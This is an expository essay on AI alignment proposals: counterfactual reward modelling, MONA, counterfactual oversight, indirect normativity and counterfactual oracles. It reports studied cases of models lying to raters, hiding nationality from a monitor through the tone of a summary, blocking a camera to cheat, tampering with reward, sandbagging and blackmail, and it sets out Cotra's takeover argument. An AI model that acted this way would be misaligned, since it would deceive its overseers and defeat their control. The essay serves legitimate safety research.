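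With counterfactual reward modelling, the designers do not have to specify that account. They choose a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. The agent predicts what reward function she would have given it if it had followed that policy, and maximises this reward function in the real world. In the grid, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that she would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Altering the real feedback does not help the agent, because it cannot change what would have happened under the safe policy.

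The agent can learn from experience to predict the feedback people would have given if it had followed the safe policy, provided that people give feedback in the same way in the real and imagined cases. This prediction may take a lot of computation, and any mistake the user would have made under the safe policy remains in the reward. Neither form of uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from feeding false information about the world into a correct reward function. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

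### Whether trained systems pursue ratings

The causal analysis describes agents that plan for reward, but it leaves open whether training would produce them. In a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that training probably would. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of tasks. To do well, Alex has to learn a lot about the world, including its raters and how its training works.

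Cotra argues, much as Wentworth does, that a model gets more reward by pursuing high ratings than by being honest whenever raters prefer a false answer. She calls pursuing ratings in this way "playing the training game". Penalties for deception might make Alex, her hypothetical model, more honest, but they might also teach it which lies raters catch. Once many copies were working with little supervision, seizing control could bring more reward than obedience. Cotra's argument doesn't require Alex to value reward for its own sake, since a system with another goal could also play along until it no longer had to. The argument does assume that developers race ahead without stronger safety measures.

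Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, attacked the idea that reward naturally becomes a system's goal in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His argument rests on what reward does in common training methods. In a simple case, the change to the network's parameters θ after an action a in situation s is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that would make the action more likely, R is the reward, and α sets the size of the step. A high reward strengthens whatever calculations led to the action. The policy doesn't need to represent R or have it as a goal for this to happen.

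Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of noticing and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does, but the trainer has never rewarded it for thinking about pressing the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that cares about rubbish has no reason to want that.

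Turner is right that reward does not become a goal by definition. But the robot in his example has no tendency to press the button because it has never earned reward by pressing it. The models in the booking experiment happened to lie during training, and the ratings reinforced lying. By Turner's own account, a system that tampers with its feedback and receives a high reward becomes more likely to do so again. Wen's and Williams's results do not settle the dispute, because each model could have learned a habit that earned high ratings without pursuing ratings as a goal.

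Cotra and Turner disagree about what a system will do in new situations. Cotra expects a capable system that discovers a better way to get high ratings to use it, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. Turner expects the system to act on the concerns that training strengthened. There is some evidence for each view. When Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being and hardly ever stated an openly harmful motive. This fits Turner's view better, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. On the other hand, the harmful behaviours often carried over to settings where the researchers had not trained them. In a 2024 study, Carson Denison and co-authors trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. Some then tampered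 with their own reward, but only very rarely.

### Defence by peers

Evaluators may be able to resist a system's influence, whatever its motives, if they have help from comparably capable AIs. Christiano expects supervisors to gain the abilities of the systems they oversee by using other AIs as assistants. An AI far more intelligent than a person might get a high rating for a bad answer, but it would have much more trouble fooling an evaluator with similar abilities.

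The assistants could help in advance, by finding security holes and biases in the way people evaluate answers. They could also examine each answer for manipulation before the evaluator reads it. If they convince the evaluator that an answer is manipulative, the evaluator lowers its score. Christiano hopes this would rarely be necessary, because a system that expects evaluators to close a loophole gains little from exploiting it.

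The assistants might manipulate people too, so Christiano would have each one checked by a safer one, until the last is safe enough to advise people directly. An assistant could be safer because it is less intelligent, has less time to think, may send only short messages, or faces stricter evaluation. The chain works only if pointing out a possible exploit is easier than carrying it out in at least one of these respects. For example, an assistant might notice that an answer asks the rater to run an unknown program, and warn about it in one sentence without working out what the program does. Christiano finds it very plausible that this condition holds, mainly because he has not seen an error that was harder to point out than to exploit.

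A clear counterexample would be an exploit that no weaker or more restricted assistant could flag. Christiano considers the possibility that even an AI's peers cannot assess its arguments without becoming vulnerable to manipulation, and says the prospects would then look bleak. In his worst case, people cannot understand the best plan, the process that produced it or the reasons to think it safe, and no AI that is easier to understand can make it safe. He thinks this is unlikely but has no compelling argument against it.

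Williams and colleagues ran a rough, small test of this defence. They used GPT-4o-mini, chosen for its better judgement, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge often missed. In the therapy and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful answers, but the trained model still learned to produce them because training on borderline conversations that passed the filter pushed it towards such answers. This is only modest evidence against Christiano, because his assistants would explain a suspected exploit to a person and would have an incentive to find it. But it shows that a judge can be better than the system it checks and still miss subtle manipulation. Assistants trained on similar data may also share blind spots,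 as several reward models did in the experiments on overoptimisation.

Christiano added a second defence, which he called safety valves. People could regularly stage arguments in which one AI has to defend an obvious falsehood but gets more time or information than its opponent. If it wins, it has revealed a flaw that people can fix, and little harm is done. This works only if the AI is trying to maximise its score in the current episode alone. An AI that loses on purpose so that it can attack later would leave the flaw hidden. Christiano thought none of the problems he listed were fatal, but said he would not want to rely on the proposal without stronger security arguments.

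### Approval without long-term reward

Training can also limit how far ahead a system has an incentive to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action to maximise the reward from that step and all later ones:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

If it can disable a sensor at one step and collect undeserved reward at the next, training credits the sabotage with that later reward. MONA maximises only

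rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the action, based on how useful they expect it to be later. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if an overseer judges each step sensible in advance. The researchers use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt's team to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

They compared the methods in three environments. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

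In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, which the monitor did not detect. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and then rejected the English applicant. When trained with MONA instead, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

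The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

This protection depends on how the approval is produced. In the loan task, the researchers also tried calculating approval by letting a fixed model finish the task and scoring its decision. The summariser again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because this led the fixed model to the rewarded decision. Approval must therefore reflect how good a plan seems to the overseer, not how it turns out. MONA may also reduce performance, because an overseer will not approve a good move whose value they cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA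 probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

MONA removes the incentive to tamper now to collect a reward later. The agent still gains by manipulating whoever approves its current action, for example with a single persuasive lie. In the programming task, the agent could also cheat in one step by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues expect one-step tricks to be easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

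The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a known good policy, which real developers would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

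| Training in Camera Dropbox | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA researchers released, not from new full-length training. Heath's own runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. The learned approval may have discouraged cheating, or it may have been too weak to teach the agent much, since an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath notes that with longer training, the agent could either become competent and honest or start blocking the camera again.

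## Predicting what a person would conclude after long deliberation

Counterfactual reward modelling uses the judgement a user would have given, which nobody collects, so an AI system cannot influence it by flattering or threatening the user. However, any mistakes in that judgement remain. Christiano went further and proposed defining the right action as the one a person would choose after long deliberation, with time to notice and correct mistakes.

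The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of approach indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

### The 2012 definition

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define exactly an AI goal based on what a person would conclude after long deliberation. As described in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, the construction starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and a simulated environment in which that brain can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The brain arrives at a utility function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are, and that function becomes the AI's goal.

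The definition can be precise even if nobody runs the simulation. The blog post compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which has one exact value even though no computer could count that high. Mathematicians can still estimate the number closely, and the hope is that an AI could likewise estimate what the brain would conclude.

An AI that is unsure what a person would conclude after long deliberation would weigh the possibilities. Suppose it can build a dam or leave a valley alone, and it knows that the person would score the untouched valley at 0.5. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the person would score the dam at 0.8 and a 40 per cent chance of 0.1. Building immediately has an expected score of 0.52. If the AI can first find out which score is right, and doing so lowers the final score by 0.02, it will build only if the dam's score is 0.8, and the expected score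 rises to 0.66. An AI with this goal therefore often has a reason to learn more about people before it does anything drastic.

Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked that the design requires its builders to assume less about the nature of morality than a rival proposal did.

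In another essay, *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano moves the definition from outcomes to actions. The 2012 version scores a possible world w by how good a person would judge it after idealised reflection. The new version scores an action a in the same way:

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection

This spares the designers from deciding in advance how an AI should connect actions to consequences, or what probabilities it should give to different possible worlds. The person can work these out while reflecting. Actions may also be easier to judge than whole worlds, which are so large and strange that someone might have to become a very different person to evaluate them.

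Judging an action requires predicting its consequences, so the imagined reflection has to produce good forecasts as well as good ethical judgements. Christiano thinks this demand is modest, because the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI it guides. If the AI can't predict that people would like some benefit of an action, it could not have chosen the action for that benefit anyway. He is less sure that a capable AI could be built around scores for actions, since its internal parts may work best when they all serve a goal about the state of the world.

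### Asking a question-answering box

Christiano's later essay *Safe AI from question-answering* starts from a box that answers yes-or-no questions. He assumes that its answers are never predictably worse than those of some reference human, meaning that nobody can describe a set of questions on which they would expect the human to be right more often. He also assumes that the box can interpret a language at least as expressive as mathematical notation. In the least convenient case, it can interpret only mathematical statements, and it answers by assigning probabilities to them.

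The AI makes every decision by asking the box which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length. To put this question in mathematical form, the designers need three things:

1. A definition of the user. They collect examples of how the user responds to various inputs and specify a procedure for learning a model from them. Running the procedure may be hopelessly slow, but it still defines the model.
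2. A definition of the deliberation. They describe a simple interactive environment in which the modelled user can think for as long as necessary. The user might become smarter, develop new branches of science or simulate an entire civilisation. Amplification, which strengthens a human overseer with AI assistants, later gave this kind of deliberation a recursive form.
3. A way to read off the choice. The modelled user eventually outputs 0 or 1, and the AI takes whichever action the box considers more probable.

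Restricting the AI to two options at a time barely limits what it can do, because a long enough series of zeros and ones can encode any message. An AI that writes an email this way makes thousands of decisions.

The modelled user is free to choose on any grounds, including a detailed understanding of how the AI thinks, and could even direct the AI to rewrite its own code. To make the scheme easier to analyse, Christiano assumes a simpler rule. The user gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then chooses at random, with probabilities that satisfy

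P(1) − P(0) = U(1) − U(0)

U(1) is the utility that would result if the AI took action 1 now and then kept making its own decisions, and U(0) is the same for action 0. If U(1) is 0.55 and U(0) is 0.50, the user picks action 1 with a probability of 52.5 per cent. The AI takes the action the user is more likely to pick, which is the better one, rather than randomising as the user does. The user randomises so that the probabilities reflect how important the decision is, which the proof requires.

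### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the AI just described and B any other AI. Christiano's theorem states that if B would achieve higher expected utility than A, as judged by the user after deliberation, then there is a set of questions that B answers correctly more often than A does. Anyone can sample from this set by running B and picking one of its decisions at random.

The proof compares A and B using policies that start with B and then switch to A. Let Uₖ be the expected utility of following B for the first k decisions and A for the rest. If there are n decisions in total, U₀ is the expected utility of A alone and Uₙ is the expected utility of B alone. Here is an example with three decisions.

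| Policy | Expected utility | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 0.50 | |
| B for one decision, then A | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| B for two decisions, then A | 0.55 | 0 |
| B throughout | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Neighbouring rows differ in only one decision. In the second row, for instance, B makes the first decision and A makes the other two, whereas in the first row A makes all three. By the user's rule, the difference in utility between two such options equals the difference in the probability that each is the user's answer. B is therefore 5 percentage points more likely than A to be right about the first decision. On the second decision they are equally likely to be right, and on the third B is ahead by 15 points. (When earlier events involve chance, these are averages over the situations that B reaches.)

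Adding the changes makes every intermediate utility cancel:

(U₁ − U₀) + (U₂ − U₁) + … + (Uₙ − Uₙ₋₁) = Uₙ − U₀

This is a telescoping sum, so the changes in the example add up to 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. On a randomly chosen question, B is therefore ahead by 0.20/3, or about 6.7 percentage points. The total is positive whenever B achieves more than A, so B must be better at answering this set of questions.

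Therefore, nobody can do better than A without a better way to answer questions. The box is never predictably worse than the reference human, so that human could not expect a better outcome by making the decisions themselves.

This guarantee weakens as the number of decisions grows. If B's advantage of 0.20 is spread over a million decisions, B's probability of being right on each question is higher by an average of only two in ten million. No practical test could detect a difference that small, yet overall it would reduce utility by a fifth of the scale.

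The theorem also measures utility by what the modelled user concludes. If the model leaves out something that matters to the real user, or reaches a strange conclusion after centuries of simulated thought, A will still pursue the model's conclusion as well as the box allows. Christiano acknowledges this and says that the quality of the proposal depends on the quality of the deliberation and of the user model.

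### Nobody can run the deliberation

No one can check the definition by carrying out the deliberation, which might take longer than the age of the universe, so every design choice is harder to correct. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which designers might leave out of the model because it makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning. But the ability to suffer may also be part of what makes people care about others who suffer. The designers would be deciding a moral question, even if they thought it was a technical detail, and over hundreds of simulated years such a small choice could change the final answer.

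Christiano addresses this problem by letting the deliberation continue until its conclusions settle. If many different starting points lead to the same conclusion, the details matter less. In the blog post's analogy, the right utility function would then be like a beacon that travellers would notice from any smaller hill. According to the post, this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on.

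Other critics pointed to failures that people can already foresee, such as social pressure among the simulated thinkers. A defender replied that the thinkers could foresee them too, and could isolate part of the process and examine it from outside. One critic answered that the thinkers might think of a problem only after changing themselves so much that they no longer considered it a problem. He concluded that people should look for such flaws before anyone builds the system, while their values are still unaltered.

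To test this over a short period, developers could ask a system to predict what people will think after a weekend of reading and discussion, then hold the discussion and compare the prediction with what people then think. Success would be some evidence that the system can predict the effects of reflection, but little evidence that it can predict what people would conclude after a thousand years of it.

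Christiano calls the problems troubling but doesn't think they rule out the proposal. He expects that if it failed, it would probably fail harmlessly, and he considers success more likely than a harmful failure. This is his judgement, and he gives no argument that a harmful failure is impossible.

### A life unlike any real one

The modelled user would also live in very odd circumstances. Christiano mentions that they might become convinced they are in a simulation and behave erratically. Dai suggests that they might act selfishly, putting the simulated person's interests above the real person's. Neither reaction would necessarily be irrational, because the modelled user really would be in a simulation and would have enormous influence on the world outside.

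The AI might influence even a simulated judgement. If the thinkers try to predict what the AI will do with each possible answer, their answer depends on how the AI behaves. The AI could then gain by behaving in ways that lead them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. The natural precaution is to give the simulation no input from the AI and to keep the thinkers from simulating the AI, at least until they understand the danger.

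In later comments, Christiano described a version that avoids most of the strangeness by using predictions about people who live in the real world, protected by their own AI. Each person says what they want to happen next, or hands the decision to a later person who knows more. Ideally, these imagined people would be so similar to those who will really exist that they could not tell they were part of a definition.

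Dai objected that the chain might lead to people in futures that the AI considers very unlikely, so it would have had no reason to learn to understand them. For that reason, Christiano wanted to keep the imagined people as ordinary as possible. He also saw a problem he could not resolve. Someone far along the chain may become wise enough to see that an early decision was a mistake. But if they report it, the AI will steer towards a different future in which they never exist, so they have a motive to keep quiet.

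### No examples of the real task

Developers have no examples of conclusions reached after centuries of thought, so they would have to rely on the predictor to generalize from ordinary questions. It might even contain a hostile hypothesis that answers every testable question correctly and deliberately gives wrong answers to the rest.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that many safety failures occur when a system behaves wrongly in conditions that differ from those it trained in. He considers such changes inevitable in general settings, and believes they create uncertainty that no reward function, designed or learned in advance, can remove. His research agenda is therefore to find ways to detect unfamiliar situations.

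This objection did the most to change Christiano's direction. He admitted that a general question-answerer might not be the kind of AI people are likely to build, because many methods depend on finding strategies that work well in practice. He began to look for ways to train an AI on the same kind of problem it will have to solve.

### Human judgement outside familiar conditions

Even a perfect prediction of a person's judgement would reproduce any flaws in that judgement. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and an adversary can construct inputs that make them fail badly. Dai argues that human values probably have the same weaknesses. Evolution and upbringing shaped people's moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and he suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define set of situations and badly outside it.

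He illustrates this with someone playing a computer game who discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to work out whether it is permissible to switch the game off, whether saving the creatures first helps if nobody will ever resume the game, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies. Refusing to switch anything off is also risky, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

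An AI that sincerely tries to help could push people into unfamiliar situations. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, or offer pleasures that part of their mind cannot resist. While searching for what someone most wants, it might in effect search for inputs that make their values malfunction. If asked for moral arguments, it might give one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. A person who deliberates for centuries with ever more powerful tools would face all these dangers.

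Other people's AIs could manipulate a person's deliberation on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage, because it is easy to measure whether someone has adopted a belief, and an AI can therefore readily learn to instil it. A defender needs to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define the difference. Cutting the person off from all outside contact would keep manipulators away but also stunt the person's moral development.

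One researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is new to them, and that such reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might reach correct judgements given enough time and friendly discussion, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it. He cited cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases where people had already exploited weaknesses in human reasoning without superhuman persuasion.

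Another participant thought Dai trusted reflection too much. If someone's theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, a gut feeling that killing is wrong may be the only thing that stops them. Dai came to see intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true.

Philosophical arguments can also change people's values when nobody is manipulating them. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth, so people should trust those beliefs less. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that such arguments support drastic revisions to human values, and conclude that an approach to alignment that cannot handle them is incomplete. This is a difficulty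 for the modelled user because anyone who accepts such an argument will regard the new values as an improvement. The commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* adds that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their social surroundings, including what earns them status. Two faithful models of the same person could then reach different conclusions in different simulated societies.

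Christiano agrees that deliberating well is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values. He suggests research into what corrupts people's values and into AI systems that help people work out what they want. But he treats this as a different problem from making an AI that tries to do what its user wants, which is the problem he chose to work on.

Dai suggests keeping long deliberation as a safeguard. He imagines an AI whose final goal is whatever copies of people would eventually agree on if they lived together in a safe, familiar virtual environment. Because predicting this is so difficult, the AI would for now learn from real people instead. If those people later became corrupted, an AI that had grown capable enough could stop relying on them and work from the original goal. But if that goal were badly defined, the AI would be dangerous, because it would have a reason to ignore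 people's attempts to correct it.

### How well language models predict judgements

Language models can now discuss ordinary moral questions, which no machine could do when Christiano wrote these proposals. In 2023, Danica Dillion and co-authors compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

Later studies have had more mixed results. In 2025, Marcel Binz and co-authors presented Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing psychological models did, including on some tasks that differed from those it was trained on.

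The same year, Sarah Schröder and co-authors made small changes to the wording of moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning, as replacing "rats" with "cats" would in a sentence about poison. People's ratings followed the change in meaning much more closely than those of the language models, including Centaur. A model can therefore agree closely with people on familiar scenarios and still fail to respond to what makes a new one different. Predicting what a person would conclude after long deliberation would require responding to such differences.

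A model that predicts average ratings well may still predict one individual's answers badly. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and co-authors gave language models extensive data about particular people and asked them to answer as those people would in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the models' answers and the real ones averaged only about 0.2. This figure is more relevant than agreement with average ratings for a scheme that defines the right action by one user's verdict.

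Models can also add mistakes of their own. Vanessa Cheung and co-authors reported in 2025 that language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did, and that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was reworded. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests, but the tests compare models with answers that people gave after minutes of thought at most. Even a perfect score would therefore measure how well a model predicts a different judgement from the one in Christiano's definition.

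### Does this weaken the old worry?

Researchers had warned for years that nobody could specify human values. Taylor et al. (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that these values are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the difficulty of specifying "beneficial behavior" as a reason to build agents that learn it.

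In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people less worried about this. MIRI had described the problem of writing down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, and that developers could inspect its answers and use it in other programs before anyone had built a superintelligence. He did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values, which is a separate problem.

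Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and thinks only its preferences are hard to control. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers must get all of it into the AI's preferences, using methods that are unreliable even for something simple. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine: the machine would need them, but getting them was never the main obstacle. He granted that because he had not foreseen GPT-4, earlier explanations had not stressed the distinction at every point. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was replying to.

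Others tried to state the remaining disagreement. Barnett's side held that a developer can now specify human values in one short instruction, "ask GPT what is good". An opponent objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short and solves nothing. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks the context and may be less intelligent than the AI asking for advice, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge of the situation.

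A more technical objection is that training may still favour the wrong goal even if the AI predicts human judgements well. Suppose that training favours goals that are simple to describe in terms of what the AI already knows, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. With a crude understanding of the world, the AI might need 1,000 bits to describe human values and 980 to describe "whatever gets high ratings". With a much better understanding, it might need only 50 and 30. The ratings goal would still be 20 bits shorter, which makes it about a million times more likely. These numbers are invented, and the gap could shrink as models improve, but better prediction alone does not show that it will.

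Some participants questioned whether predicting preferences is sharply distinct from having them. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own, given that training visibly changes how models behave. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI might not need to share human motives. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough for practical use on new images, and the same might be true of an AI with a complicated mix of strange motives.

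Anthropic's blackmail tests give some support to both sides. Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in the tests, though it would almost certainly have condemned blackmail if asked. As Yudkowsky's distinction would suggest, its ability to predict how people would judge blackmail did not control what it did. But training on the constitution documents and stories made blackmail much rarer, which would be hard to explain if a model's understanding of values in text had no influence on its actions.

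Christiano's question-answering design avoids part of this dispute because a simple program takes whichever action the box reports as more probable, whether or not the box cares about the user. But the design still needs the box to report its best estimate, and a box trained on human approval of its answers might have learned to report whatever its trainers would find convincing instead.

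## Reviewing a random sample of decisions and predicting the rest

In counterfactual oversight, a human reviews a small random sample of a system's decisions, and the system makes every decision as it predicts the human would want if they reviewed it. People can sometimes check these predictions, unlike predictions of what a person would conclude after centuries of deliberation. Christiano describes the scheme in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*.

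One of his examples is a program that trades assets. If it simply buys whatever should be worth more tomorrow, it will sometimes buy something that is about to be frozen or that it would be unethical to own. A human could catch these cases, but the program trades too fast for anyone to approve each purchase. Under counterfactual oversight, it does the following for each decision:

1. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001 per cent.
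2. On heads, it sends the decision and its context to a human, who may take hours to reply. On tails, it consults nobody.
3. In either case, it immediately predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads.
4. It acts on that prediction. When a real verdict arrives, it uses the verdict to improve later predictions.

The system therefore takes no action that it predicts the human would object to. Because reviews are rare, each one can take a long time, and a committee or even a whole electorate could act as the reviewer.

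Christiano gives two reasons for actually reviewing some decisions: reviewers need practice, and the predictor needs data. A capable predictor may need few examples, because it can draw on other knowledge. For example, someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" will expect an objection to any plan that involves dropping them.

If the predictor is very good, any failure is either a rare prediction error or a mistake that the human would also have made. If the predictor is weak, the system will make mistakes that a human would have caught, but not because it has different preferences from the human. Developers can measure how good the predictor is by recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people think about them at length, and testing whether the system or a person deciding quickly better predicts the conclusions they reach.

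### Why the sample is representative

A system can fail when the cases it handles in use differ from those it was trained on. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that reviewing a random sample of its decisions rules out any noticeable difference between the two sets of cases.

Let x be a situation, a the system's decision, and H the event that the coin comes up heads, which has probability p. If the system can't foresee the coin, heads is equally likely whatever the situation and the decision. Bayes' rule then gives

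P(x, a | H) = P(H | x, a) · P(x, a) / P(H) = p · P(x, a) / p = P(x, a)

The reviewed decisions therefore have the same distribution as all decisions, so the system's average performance on them is an unbiased estimate of its average performance overall. If the system could predict the coin flip that determines whether a decision is reviewed, P(H | x, a) would no longer equal p, and the system could behave well on the decisions that would be reviewed and badly on the rest.

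Christiano says this is close to what careful developers already do when they keep labelling new data after releasing a system. He would be surprised if they ever needed a cryptographically secure coin. But the idea changed his view of AI control. He had expected human feedback to be useful only as extra information for an AI whose goals were defined in some other way, and he came to think it could help define good behaviour.

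### Rare disasters

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and humans review one in 100,000, which is ten a day. If one decision in a million is disastrous, there will be about one disaster a day. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of review, so reviewers will see one about every 100,000 days, or 274 years.

A good record does little to rule out such faults. If reviewers checked 3,650 decisions in a year and found no faults, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 820 decisions a day were faulty. To show with the same confidence that the fault rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million faultless reviews, which would take about 820 years at that pace. If they reviewed one decision in 100, they would see a disaster about every 100 days, but they would have to do 10,000 reviews a day, and the first disaster would probably happen long before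 they reviewed one.

The system might avoid disasters that no reviewer has seen, just as it can predict that a reviewer would object to dropping boxes. But that depends on how well it generalises, which the sampling guarantee doesn't cover.

Developers could instead choose which decisions to review. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, describes a project on counterfactual oversight in which Christiano proposed sending people the decisions where feedback would most reduce the system's uncertainty. For instance, a phone that had never interrupted a call with a calendar reminder could prompt its user to say whether it should have. This makes better use of reviewers' time, but the chosen decisions no longer represent the rest, and the system will not send reviewers the decisions it is confidently wrong about. Developers could review some decisions at random to estimate average performance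 and choose others to look for dangerous cases.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Predictions can also change what they predict. If an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) forecasts a bank run and many people trust it, they may withdraw their money and cause one, which would make the forecast self-confirming.

Developers might train an oracle with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true beliefs. This works only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the chance of a bank run depends on the announced chance p:

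f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The table applies this formula and the quadratic scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster's score is twice the probability it assigned to what happened, minus the sum p² + (1 − p)².

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
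| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Three forecasts are exactly right once people have heard them. But an oracle gets the highest score by announcing that a run is certain, a forecast that is slightly inaccurate and very harmful. Scoring rules give higher expected scores when outcomes are easier to predict, so an oracle that can influence the outcome can raise its expected score by making the outcome more predictable.

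Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is typical. Under fairly mild conditions, a forecast that maximises the expected score is almost never accurate, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For questions with two answers, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as we like, provided that the forecast has limited influence. These rules are impractical, however, because they make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more answers, no scoring rule can make the error as small as we like.

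Another approach is to adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed, and then repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to accurate forecasts, but the final forecast depends on the first one. In the bank example, repeated corrections move a first forecast of 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and one of 70 per cent to 90 per cent. The oracle's early guesses can therefore determine whether a run is likely, even though causing one isn't its objective.

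### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. Otherwise, the oracle receives nothing and its operators shut it down before they read the answer. The reward is

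R = I · S(F, o)

F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. The oracle is rewarded only when an erasure happens, so its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, and in that case the answer can't affect F. An answer that persuades someone to release the oracle gets no reward, because it wasn't erased.

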